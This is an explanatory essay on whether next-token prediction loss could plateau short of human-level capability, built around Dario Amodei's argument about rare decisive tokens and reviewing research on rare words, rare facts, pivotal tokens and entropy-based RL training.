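# Whether next-token prediction can plateau before human-level capability

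## The objective, and the argument that it could stop short

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained on next-token prediction, which means guessing the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. By doing this over trillions of tokens, they also learn translation, arithmetic and programming. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described one way this method might plateau before models match human ability. He suspected the problem would be the training score, which averages over all tokens. The tokens that matter most for difficult work may be too rare to affect that average much.

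### How the score works

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". At each point the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it gives 10% to "really" after "I", 50% to "like" after "I really", and 2% to "chocolate" after "I really like". The loss on each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the loss is close to zero when that probability is near 100% and grows as the probability falls. Here the three losses are 2.3, 0.7 and 3.9. Their average, 2.3, is the cross-entropy loss, or "the loss" for short. Training lowers this average by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, in small steps. Researchers then measure the loss on text they kept out of the training set.

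Some sources instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. In the example, the perplexity is 10, meaning that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were picking among ten equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity" is therefore another name for the loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published log-perplexity figures for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

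Predicting the next word well requires knowledge. Wei's *Some intuitions about large language models* gives several examples. A model needs geography to finish "The capital of Denmark is", and it must add to finish a line from a first-grade arithmetic exam. Wei also gives an example where knowledge doesn't help, a sentence that stops just before naming his favourite colour.

No predictor can bring the loss to zero when the same text can continue in more than one way. Suppose half of all writers follow "I really like" with "chocolate" and the other half with "coffee". A perfect predictor gives 50% to each, and its loss is still 0.69 every time. A worse model that gives 80% to "chocolate" and 20% to "coffee" averages 0.92. The 0.69 is the irreducible loss, which comes from the variation in the text. The worse model's additional 0.22 or so is reducible loss, which further training can remove.

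Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, a paper that Amodei co-authored while at OpenAI, state the general version:

loss = entropy of the true data + divergence of the model from the true data

The entropy is the average uncertainty in the text itself. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero only when the two match. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) splits the loss into these two terms at every position in a text, given the tokens before it. Since extra context never raises the entropy, the lowest achievable loss depends partly on how much of the preceding text the model can use.

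Nobody knows where the floor is for ordinary language. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate from the largest language models of 2020, and six years later OpenAI's Pachocki still listed the unknown floor among the measure's weaknesses.

The first and broadest stage of training, called pretraining, is next-token prediction on a very large body of text. It produces the base model. In reinforcement learning (RL), which usually comes later, the model produces its own outputs and training pushes it towards those that earn a higher reward. The reward can come from a person's rating, a program that checks the answer, or another model.

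### What Amodei said

In the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei what he would blame if scaling stalled before human level. Scaling means using ever larger models with more data and computing power.

Amodei first considered other possible causes of a plateau. Developers might run out of text, and a naive look suggested they were not that far from doing so. The available compute might also not be enough. He would not have bet on either. The network's architecture could also be at fault. Older designs such as recurrent networks have trouble using text from much earlier in a document, whereas the transformer, the design behind current language models, can access it directly. He said he would be very surprised if models hit a plateau and the architecture was not to blame, because the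 things they could not do no longer seemed to him different in kind from the things they could.

If a plateau appeared anyway, his explanation would be that "there's something wrong with the loss when you train on next word prediction". He gave the example of programming, where working at a really high level means caring about some tokens much more than others, and those tokens are rare. Training concentrates on whatever accounts for the most entropy, so the signal from the rare tokens gets lost in the noise.

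Suppose a program has a thousand tokens, most of them names, brackets and comments. One token is a comparison where "less than" is correct and "less than or equal to" makes the program crash on the last item of a list. If a model raises its probability for the correct sign from 60% to 99%, it goes from unreliable to dependable at the one token that decides whether the program runs, but its average loss over the program falls by only 0.0005. A slightly better guess at how programmers word their comments could easily lower the loss by more.

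Amodei did not expect a plateau, "for a number of reasons" that he did not list. He would suspect the loss function if he were told that a much bigger model of 2024 was no better than its predecessor and that every architecture had failed too. He was ranking the possible causes of a plateau he thought unlikely, so it is a mistake to quote him as forecasting one. He also had some reason to distrust his hunches on this question. After GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, he had wondered whether developers should start adding RL rather than scale prediction further, since the model already seemed to have grasped the essence of language, but scaling prediction continued to bring improvements.

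When Patel asked what could replace next-token prediction, Amodei answered "some kind of RL". He mentioned several kinds, including RL against a set objective and Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model judges outputs by a written list of principles. With any of them, developers have to decide what they want the model to do and build a reward that measures it, which he thought would slow things down a bit. Next-token prediction doesn't require this work because the text itself supplies the correct next token.

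### The argument in three premises

This was a spoken answer, and it runs several claims together. Pulled apart, it needs three premises:

1. The loss weights tokens by something other than their importance. Each token counts once in the average, and the largest contributions come from the tokens that are hardest to guess, whether or not anything hangs on them.
2. Success at hard tasks hangs on a few decisive tokens. A decisive token is one whose choice largely settles whether the whole answer succeeds, like the comparison sign in the program above.
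3. Scaling does not make up for the mismatch. Larger models and more data lower the average, but they leave the decisive tokens too poorly predicted for the task to come out right.

If all three hold, a developer can keep enlarging models and lowering the loss, but the models will still plateau below the level of skilled people at work that depends on decisive tokens. More of the same training will not fix this, so the developer has to change the objective.

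The claim about scaling probably matters most, because the other two could be true and only delay progress. A rare token still gives a training signal whenever it appears, and a thousand times as much varied code should contain roughly a thousand times as many rare tokens. The argument that progress would halt requires a qualitative barrier, meaning a shortfall that no amount of the same training would close. A quantitative gap, which would close at some finite scale, would only mean that prediction needs a lot of training to reach human level.

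Another remark by Amodei in the same interview gives some support for the gap. He noted that models seem to acquire addition suddenly, but the probability they give to the right answer rises from one in a million to one in a thousand long before they get a sum right. So training was improving their predictions of the token that mattered while the models still failed every test. But addition is an easy skill with many examples in ordinary text, and it would be rash to assume the same of a choice that determines the outcome of a month of research.

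Amodei said that human level had turned out to be a broad range, which models entered at different times for different tasks. In 2023 he thought they might already be superhuman at writing a page without the letter E, but were only beginning to prove simple theorems. A plateau could therefore leave a model well above people in one kind of work and below them in another. If the three premises are right, the model should be weakest at tasks where a few rare choices determine the outcome, and this prediction can be tested.

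### What "plateau" can mean

People who argue about a plateau often have different events in mind.

The loss may stop falling, either because the model has learned everything there is to learn from the text or because it is stuck. The loss curve alone can't distinguish the two, because the lowest achievable loss is unknown. Even when the loss is close to that minimum, further training may still be useful. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate images and then retrained them to classify images. Classification kept improving with model size even where the generative loss had begun to level off, and they suggested that much of the meaning may lie in the "last few bits". Amodei's later worry also starts from the idea that a small part of the loss can account for much of what matters, though in the image experiments larger models did capture that part.

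The loss may also keep falling while capability, measured by the tasks a model can complete, does not rise. The three premises predict this kind of plateau, which cannot be detected from a loss curve alone.

Or both may continue but become too expensive for anyone to afford. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) describes something close to this. If GPT-5 had matched the growth in compute of earlier GPT models, its pretraining would have taken about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that such a run would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. According to Epoch, OpenAI instead used less pretraining compute on GPT-5 than on the model before it. Transformer called this a pause, since data centres take time to build and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

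People mixed up these meanings during the first big scare, in late 2024. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024) relays press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed by their latest large training runs. OpenAI's model, known as Orion, was reportedly more capable than its predecessors, but the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The research firm SemiAnalysis replied that Anthropic's unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as it should, and that Anthropic was using it to improve a smaller model for reasons of cost. Both accounts could be true, and neither shows that the loss had stopped falling.

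### Prediction alone, and the systems of 2026

Since then, developers have added RL, which Amodei had named as the fallback. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that after GPT-4, companies made little progress in scaling up pretraining and added large amounts of RL on top of it, producing OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. In a second interview, Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei counted both prediction and RL among the objectives that can scale, and said both were still bringing gains.

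The RL stage makes a large difference to capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage at all. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on his figures, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same pretraining loss, about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees the same pattern over a longer period. He writes that OpenAI's loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while later training stages produced nearly all the progress, and that the loss then began to fall again. Capability can evidently rise while pretraining loss stays flat, which discussions of a plateau tend to leave out.

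Companies would have turned to RL even if prediction still worked, provided RL was the cheaper next improvement, so the turn does not prove Amodei's suspicion right. His remark about speed has held up better. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the current bet as training on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of purpose-built environments. For computer use, that can mean building copies of Slack, Gmail and other common applications for models to practise on, which takes a great deal of labour.

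The question has therefore become partly a counterfactual one about how far prediction alone would have gone. The finished systems cannot settle it, because they were trained with both prediction and RL, and the people who build them describe the mixture differently. OpenAI's Pachocki writes that RL is one of several techniques that elicit abilities already latent in the base model. Kaplan writes that the RL stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code. On Pachocki's description, most of what the systems of 2026 can do would come from prediction, whereas Kaplan's implies that RL added some abilities that prediction had not produced.

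## How the average loss divides the training signal among tokens

The same 1,000-token program, now with five decisive tokens, shows how far a model's average loss and its usefulness can diverge. Suppose the model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.5 at each decisive token, and each of the other 995 tokens has a loss of 0.9 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is the natural one.) Then suppose the probability at the five decisive tokens rises to 0.95 and nothing else changes.

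| | Decisive tokens at 0.5 | Decisive tokens at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all five are right | 3.1% | 77.4% |
| Loss on the five together | 3.47 nats | 0.26 nats |
| Loss on the other 995 together | 895.5 nats | 895.5 nats |
| Average loss per token | 0.8990 nats | 0.8958 nats |

When the model goes from almost never writing a working program to writing one about three times in four, its average loss falls by 0.0032 nats, or 0.36%. Raising its probability for each of the other 995 tokens from 40.7% to 40.8% would have lowered the average loss by the same amount without fixing any programs.

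For simplicity, the example assumes that the program works only if all five tokens are right, that the five choices are independent, and that any plausible choice will do for the other 995. It also assumes that the model samples each token once, according to its probabilities, and can't run the program and fix it. The sampling assumption matters a lot, because a model that always picks its most likely token would already succeed every time once the correct choice had a probability of 0.51, and raising that probability to 0.95 would not help.

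So a person watching the loss curve could easily miss the improvement. Training may still produce it, because dividing by 1,000 shrinks every token's contribution by the same factor. The total loss on the five decisive tokens also determines the chance of success exactly, since *e* raised to the power of −3.47 is 0.031. If training keeps lowering that loss, the program will work.

### The lowest loss is in the same place whatever the weights

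The main objection to the first premise is that cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule. This is a way of scoring forecasts under which a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. Write *q* for the true probabilities of the next token in a given context and *p* for the model's. Splitting the loss into entropy and divergence, one context at a time, gives

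average loss = Σ (share of this context in the text) × [entropy of *q* + divergence of *p* from *q*]

where the sum runs over all contexts. Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, writes the loss in much the same form. The text fixes the entropies, so a model can only change the divergences. The sum is therefore lowest when every divergence is zero, which means that the model is right in every context, including one that turns up once in a trillion tokens. Multiplying the weight of the decisive contexts by a thousand would leave that lowest point exactly where it was.

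Real models don't reach the lowest possible loss, so the weight given to each token affects what they learn. Suppose a model is too small to tell two situations apart. In 99 cases out of 100 the correct sign is "less than", and in the other it is "less than or equal to". The model's best prediction is 99% and 1% in both situations, so it will nearly always be wrong in the rare one. If the rare case counted 99 times as much, the model would predict 50% for each sign. A model that can tell the situations apart gets both right under either weighting.

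Limited data has a similar effect, since a context that appears twice may not reveal the rule behind it. So does limited training time, because the weights affect what a model learns first. The first premise would still be true if capacity, data and training time were all ample, but it can contribute to a plateau only when at least one of them is limited.

### What an unpredictable token contributes

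At each position the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient, which tells the training procedure how to change each score, has a simple form:

gradient for a token's score = predicted probability − (1 if this token came next, 0 if it did not)

Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. If the model gave the correct comparison sign a probability of 0.5, the gradient for that sign's score is −0.5 and the score goes up. At a probability of 0.95, the gradient is only −0.05. For a closing bracket that the model predicted with a probability of 99.9%, the gradient is −0.001, so a token that the model already predicts with near certainty contributes almost nothing each time it appears.

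Tokens that nobody could predict, by contrast, add variance to training but don't push the model in a consistent direction once it has learned their distribution. Suppose a model has learned to give 50% each to "chocolate" and "coffee" in the sentence that ends equally often in either. Each time "chocolate" comes up, training raises its score and lowers the score of "coffee" by the same amount, and each time "coffee" comes up, training does the reverse. Over many sentences these changes cancel, because the average gradient for each word's score is its predicted probability minus its true probability, and here the two are equal.

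Amodei worried that this kind of noise hides the signal from the rare tokens. For a rough calculation of an unfavourable case, suppose every token in the program pushes on the same number inside the network. The five decisive tokens each push it by 0.5 in the same direction, for a total of 2.5. The other 995 each push it by 0.5 in random directions, which typically leaves a net push of about 16, so within one program the noise is much larger than the signal. But the steady push grows in proportion to the number of programs, while the random push grows only with the square root of that number. The two are equal after about 40 programs, and the steady push is ten times larger after about 4,000.

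This works only if the decisive tokens in different programs move the model's parameters in similar directions, which requires them to follow some shared rule. The rule about where a loop should stop comes up constantly, but a choice that depends on a peculiarity of one piece of software may never come up again, so its effect on the parameters would not accumulate.

Training can only lower the reducible loss, so Amodei's description of it as concentrating on whatever accounts for the most entropy can't be quite right. In the example, the five decisive tokens make up only 0.4% of the total loss. But programmers choose names and comments fairly freely, so suppose that 0.85 of the 0.9 nats on each ordinary token is irreducible. The reducible loss on the ordinary tokens then totals about 50 nats. If the code before the decisive tokens settles which choice is correct, all 3.47 nats of their loss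 are reducible, which is 6.5% of the total reducible loss. Once the model has cut the reducible loss on each ordinary token to 0.01 nats, the decisive tokens' share rises to 26%, assuming their own loss hasn't changed.

With these invented numbers, the decisive tokens matter more to training as the model learns the rest of the text. The irreducible loss of ordinary text is unknown, so it is unclear how closely real training follows this pattern. Reducible loss also measures only how much the model can still improve, not how hard that improvement is. Predicting the correct sign may require tracing a loop through several steps that the model can't yet carry out, while small improvements in phrasing could remain easier to learn for a long time.

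### Rare words

"Rare" can mean at least three things. A token may be a rare word, such as an unusual surname. It may be a common token that completes a rare fact or follows a rare context, such as "Florence" when it is given as the birthplace of an obscure sculptor. Or it may be a very common token, such as "not" or the less-than sign, that happens to decide the outcome in a particular passage. Amodei's argument depends on tokens that decide outcomes, but most measurements concern rare words and rare facts.

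Each rare word makes up a tiny part of a text, but together rare words make up a large part. Under a rule of thumb called Zipf's law, the hundredth most frequent word appears about a hundredth as often as the most frequent one. To study how this affects training, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, trained GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI design, and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each covered about a tenth of the data. The model made little or no progress on the rarest groups when trained with stochastic gradient descent, which changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. It made progress on every group when trained with Adam, the method language model developers normally use.

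They explain the difference with a toy problem in which each word has its own parameter. Under gradient descent, the error that remains after *t* steps is

(1 − step size × frequency of the word)^*t* × initial error

If the most common word makes up a tenth of the text, gradient descent becomes unstable at step sizes above 10. At a step size of 10, the model learns that word in a single step, but a word that makes up one ten-thousandth of the text still has 37% of its error after a thousand steps. Adam divides each parameter's change by the recent size of its gradients, so the effect of frequency roughly cancels. For a simplified prediction problem, Kunstner and colleagues proved that under gradient descent the loss on a word falls in proportion to 1/(frequency × time). A word a thousand times rarer therefore takes a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. The rate doesn't depend on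 frequency under sign descent, a simpler method related to Adam that uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient.

The same thing happened with images. The dataset combined handwritten digits, with about 5,000 pictures of each digit, and some 10,000 new classes with five pictures each. Gradient descent stalled on the rare classes, which made up half the data, even when every step used the entire dataset. Small random samples that missed the rare classes therefore couldn't have caused the stall.

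This is good evidence that a token can get too little training because it is rare, and that switching to Adam, a standard optimiser, removes most of the problem for rare words. I am less confident that it does the same for decisive tokens. Adam can separately adjust a rare word's own parameters in the last layer of the network, but a decisive "less than" shares its last-layer parameters with every routine "less than". Kunstner and colleagues suggest that Adam might also help with rare rules needed to understand a passage, if the intermediate layers capture them, but they didn't test this.

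In Kim's experiments, the average loss improved while predictions of rare words got worse. Kim trained 85-million-parameter models on the same data with the same computing power, and varied only the vocabulary size, from 24,000 tokens to 196,000. Between the smallest vocabulary and the largest, the loss on the 2,500 most common words fell by about 0.1 nats, while the loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.18 nats to 13.40. The overall loss still fell from 3.179 to 3.136, because the common words account for about three quarters of it.

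The larger vocabulary caused the rise, so the result doesn't show that the model gets worse at predicting rare words as training goes on. A vocabulary of 24,000 already has a single token for nearly every common word. The entries added beyond that are mostly rare strings that the model sees few examples of. When Kim trained the same model on several times as much text, the loss on the rarest words was lower at both ends of the range (10.2 and 11.8 nats).

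Larger models did not get worse at predicting rare words either, but they barely improved. Pythia is a family of open models trained on identical data. Between its versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the loss on common words fell from 3.01 to 2.55 nats, while the loss on rare words fell only from 4.99 to 4.93. This seems to support the first premise, though it is hard to say how strongly. Nobody can guess most unusual names before they appear, so a good part of the 4.93 may be irreducible.

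It is also unclear how much rare words matter for accuracy. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks rose with the larger vocabularies, even as predictions of rare words got worse. Kim attributes this to the 2,500 most common words, which make up 72% to 78% of the text in those benchmarks. Machine translation may be an exception. Earlier researchers found that more uneven word frequencies make translations worse, and Kim suspects that mistakes on rare words do more harm in translation.

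### Rare facts

Early evidence suggested that language models learn rare facts poorly. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer of a quiz question, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. To check whether the documents caused the difference, they trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had lost many documents.

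Kandpal and colleagues then extrapolated the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, but so slowly that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people. Their introduction gives a lower figure, 10¹⁵. Both figures are far beyond the size of any model whose parameter count is public.

Later models have done better than this suggested, and their remaining failures look different. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared, and counted the fact as encoded if the model could supply it by completing the sentence or answering a question placed there. They then asked about the same facts without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98%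 of the facts.

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from obscure pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages. The gap was much larger in recall. Without intermediate reasoning, the model could answer questions about 63.3% of the encoded obscure facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones. Reasoning before answering raised recall of the obscure facts by about 20 percentage points.

Completing a sentence from its original passage is very close to what the prediction loss trains a model to do. So training on this loss had worked even for the rare facts tested, and the models' difficulty was in using them in other contexts. This is consistent with the scoring-rule argument, which guarantees correct predictions only in the contexts that make up the text, and those may rarely include a bare question about an obscure page. Calderon and colleagues caution that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent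 facts. Their test also differs from the one in 2022, so it doesn't directly refute the old extrapolation.

For more obscure facts, storage still seems to be the limit. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did not know significantly more than older ones of the same size, although reasoning at a given size has improved quickly. Li argues that a fact such as the year an institution was founded can't be worked out from other facts, so a model has to use some of its limited storage to hold it. Even the largest model could not reliably name the field and one real work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

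Size and frequency can partly make up for each other. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. They fitted the formula

quality of recall = σ(α log *P* + β log *S* + γ)

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The other letters are fitted constants. These two quantities explained 60% of the variation across 16 models. Since they add up inside the curve, a large enough model can recall a thinly covered topic as well as a small model recalls a popular one. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect. Within the Qwen3.5 family, going from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters cut the share of obscure questions on which the model recalled no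 correct answer from 81% to 8.5%.

Frequency therefore matters for facts because storage and data are limited, as the scoring-rule argument implies. But a founding year is arbitrary, so the model has to memorise it. The correct comparison sign follows from a rule that many programs share, so a model that has learned the rule doesn't need to store each case separately.

### Common words that decide the outcome

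The claim closest to Amodei's comes from Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*. They write about supervised fine-tuning, a stage after pretraining in which developers train the model on example answers, still by next-token prediction. They describe a problem they call "gradient starvation", in which easy, frequent tokens use up the training signal before the model can learn the rare ones on which correct reasoning depends. In their formula, the average gradient is much larger on an easy token than on a hard one.

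Shen and colleagues support this claim by citing earlier work, and they report no measurement of these gradients in the main text. As a statement about individual tokens, the claim also conflicts with the gradient formula for cross-entropy. An easy token predicted at 99% contributes a gradient of size 0.01, while a hard one predicted at 50% contributes 0.5. Shen and colleagues themselves say that training drives the loss on easy tokens to nearly zero, and at that point the gradient is nearly zero too.

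The claim makes more sense if it is about total contributions. In the 1,000-token program, the 995 easy tokens, if predicted at 99%, would together contribute about 10, compared with 2.5 from the five decisive ones. At 99.9%, the easy tokens would contribute only 1. They could therefore dominate early in training but not later. If so, starvation should be worse at the start of pretraining than in fine-tuning, where the base model already predicts most easy tokens well. Shen and colleagues reject the objection that more scale would solve the problem, but here too they rely on other papers.

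Kunstner and colleagues measured something like starvation, but for rare words, and mainly under an optimiser that developers of large language models have replaced. Kim's averages don't establish whether decisive tokens are starved either. When the average loss on common words falls, the model may have improved at the few places where a word like "not" or "less than" decides the outcome, or it may have improved only at the many other places where those words appear. To find out, researchers have to locate the decisive tokens in an answer and track the loss on those alone.

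## Whether a few tokens decide success

Researchers can locate a decisive token by stopping a model at different points in an answer and having it write the rest many times from each point. If 30% of attempts succeed when they start just before a token, and 80% succeed when they start just after it, that token raised the chance of success by 50 percentage points. Most tests of this kind use mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

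### Pivotal and critical tokens

Microsoft used this method, which it calls pivotal token search, to build training data for Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, *Phi-4 Technical Report*, 2024). Testing every token would be slow, so the procedure estimates the chance of success at the start and end of a passage and splits the passage only if the chance has changed sharply. It repeats this on each piece, down to single tokens. It can miss two tokens in the same passage whose effects cancel out.

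In the researchers' worked example, OpenAI's GPT-4o answers a maths problem that it gets right 31% of the time. The researchers had it finish the answer 529 times from each position. Writing "negative" at one point made success likely, but writing "(a" later put the answer at risk again. Neither was the most probable token at its position. The model gave "negative" a probability of 31%, against 66% for "product", and "(a" 12%, against 88% for "(b". Many other tokens in the answer were less probable than "negative" but made little difference to the chance of success.

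Pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In another example, the model could clear the fractions from an equation by multiplying by each denominator separately or by cross-multiplying. Both methods are valid, but the model was more reliable when it cross-multiplied. Human text can teach a model how often people cross-multiply, but not which method that model is more likely to finish correctly. Further pretraining could still make the model good at both methods, and then the choice would no longer matter.

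Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, started instead with 200 incorrect solutions by Llama-3-8B, an open base model from Meta, half to school problems and half to competition problems. They had the model finish each solution 64 times from every token. Their "critical token" is the first one after which all 64 attempts fail and the success rate stays below 5% for the rest of the solution. They found one in 199 of the 200 solutions. That count is weak evidence, because the success rate has to fall to zero somewhere in any wrong solution.

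When researchers went back to the critical token and forced the model to choose a different one, about 30% of the new continuations reached the right answer, and more than 90% of the problems had at least one success in 64 attempts. So changing a single token often made a hopeless solution recoverable. The other 70% still failed, which suggests that most of these solutions had more than one place to go wrong.

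### How many there can be

There is a mathematical limit on the number of tokens with a large effect. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, prove it for a model that solves a problem with probability *V*. Take the change in the chance of success at each token, square it, and add up the squares over the whole answer. Averaged over many answers,

sum of squared changes = *V*(1 − *V*)

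For a problem that the model solves half the time, the total is 0.25. A token that moves the chance by 20 points uses up 0.04 of this, so an answer can contain at most about six such tokens on average. A hundred tokens that each moved it by 5 points would use up the same total. So tokens with a large effect must be few, but experiments are needed to establish how much of the total comes from them and how much from many small changes.

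At a success rate of 1%, the total is 0.0099, which allows at most one 20-point token in every four answers. Abdin and colleagues found that pivotal tokens were rare on very easy and very hard questions, as the formula implies, and searched only where the model succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time. Their method is therefore a poor test of Amodei's argument, which is about work that models can't yet do.

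### Uncertain tokens

A method that takes less computation uses only the probabilities that the model gives to the next token. The entropy at a position is the average loss there if the next token were drawn from those probabilities. It is 0.69 nats for an even choice between two tokens and close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured entropy on more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and a fifth were above 0.67. The tokens with the highest entropy, which Wang and colleagues call forking tokens, were words such as "however", "since" and "suppose", where the reasoning can change direction. Those with the lowest were word endings and pieces of formulas.

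They then trained base models of three sizes with RL on maths problems. In one version every token in an answer contributed to the update, and in the other only the 20% with the highest entropy did.

| Model size (parameters) | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 33.3% | 34.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| 14 billion | 45.2% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
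| 32 billion | 55.8% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. Training Llama-3.1-8B on only the top 20% also worked better than training it on all tokens, but both versions scored so low that Wang and colleagues found the comparison less convincing.

This experiment identifies the tokens RL can learn from, which aren't necessarily the tokens that decide whether an answer is right. Near-certain tokens produce almost no gradient, so leaving out the half of tokens with an entropy below 0.01 removes very little of it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) has a similar result with the same limitation. It compared one model on 2,048 tokens of mathematics before and after RL, and the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70% of the change.

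The first comparison has replicated only in part. Zhao and colleagues ran Wang's training program on the 8-billion-parameter model, and training on the top 20% of tokens scored 30.2% on AIME 2024, against 24.4% for RL on all tokens. But when they applied the same rule under their own training settings, the score was 19.3%. It rose to 32.2% when they chose the top 20% within each answer instead of across all the answers in a batch. Choosing across a batch keeps most of the tokens in long, uncertain answers and can drop every token in short, confident ones. These were single runs, and a year's AIME has only 30 problems. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the all-token training with the problems in different orders, the AIME 2024 scores had a standard deviation of 5 points.

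Their more useful contribution is to measure uncertainty and effect separately. At each position, they write

forking value = (chance that two draws of the next token differ) × (half the average squared gap in success when they differ)

The first factor comes from the model's probabilities, while the second requires finishing the answer many times from each alternative. In correct answers by the base model, the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for half of the total forking value, and the top 20% accounted for 68%. In wrong answers, the top 20% accounted for 63%. The answers were about 800 tokens long, so half the forking value was spread over about 80 tokens, far more than the five in the 1,000-token program. At the two or so most uncertain tokens in each answer, the second factor was about six times larger than at other uncertain tokens.

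This is probably the best available evidence on the second premise, and it supports a moderate version of that premise. Ranking tokens by entropy may understate the concentration but can't overstate it, because ranking them by forking value would put at least as much of the effect in the top tenth. But about a third of the effect came from tokens outside the most uncertain fifth, and the measurements come from one fairly small model on one set of maths problems.

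### What each method overlooks

Entropy is an unreliable guide to whether a single token is pivotal. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread, not how close the decision is. If a model gives 90% to one token and divides the rest evenly among 10,000 others, the entropy is 1.25 nats, almost twice that of an even choice between two. Entropy can also be low at a pivotal token. In the GPT-4o example, the entropy of the choice between "(a" and "(b" works out at only 0.37 nats. Wang's threshold of 0.67 comes from a different model, but a similar rule could easily discard such a token.

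Sampling can also miss errors that the model is almost certain to make. Suppose a model writes the wrong comparison sign 99.9% of the time. Its chance of success is already close to zero before it reaches the sign, so writing the sign causes almost no drop and pivotal token search passes over it. Such errors are what one would expect if pretraining had failed to teach the right choice. Lin's solutions may contain some. In 33 of the 100 school problems and 56 of the 100 competition problems, the critical token came before the mistake that human annotators had marked, perhaps because the model was by then almost certain to make a visible error.

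*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts from a correct solution, replaces each token in turn with the model's next most likely choices, and counts the token as critical only if every replacement leads to a wrong answer. Because this definition doesn't depend on the model being unsure, it can include a digit that the model always gets right but that would lead to a wrong answer if changed.

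### Tokens that depend on distant text

The methods so far examine answers written by models. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for important tokens in documents written by people and tested whether averaging over all tokens hides them. They wanted to know why perplexity is a poor guide to how well models handle very long inputs. They had a large model predict each token of 50 government reports twice, once with all the preceding text (up to 32,000 tokens) and once with only the latest 4,096 tokens. A token counted as key if the full text made it at least 7.4 times as probable and gave it a probability of at least 13.5%. Fewer than 10% of tokens depended on the full text this strongly.

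They then compared various models' perplexity with their scores on three long-input benchmarks. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so an ideal measure would have a correlation of −1.

| Benchmark | Perplexity on all tokens | Perplexity on key tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

On two of the benchmarks, models with better average perplexity tended to score slightly worse. Similarly, *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) reports that neither pretraining loss nor the loss in later training on long texts tracks long-context ability.

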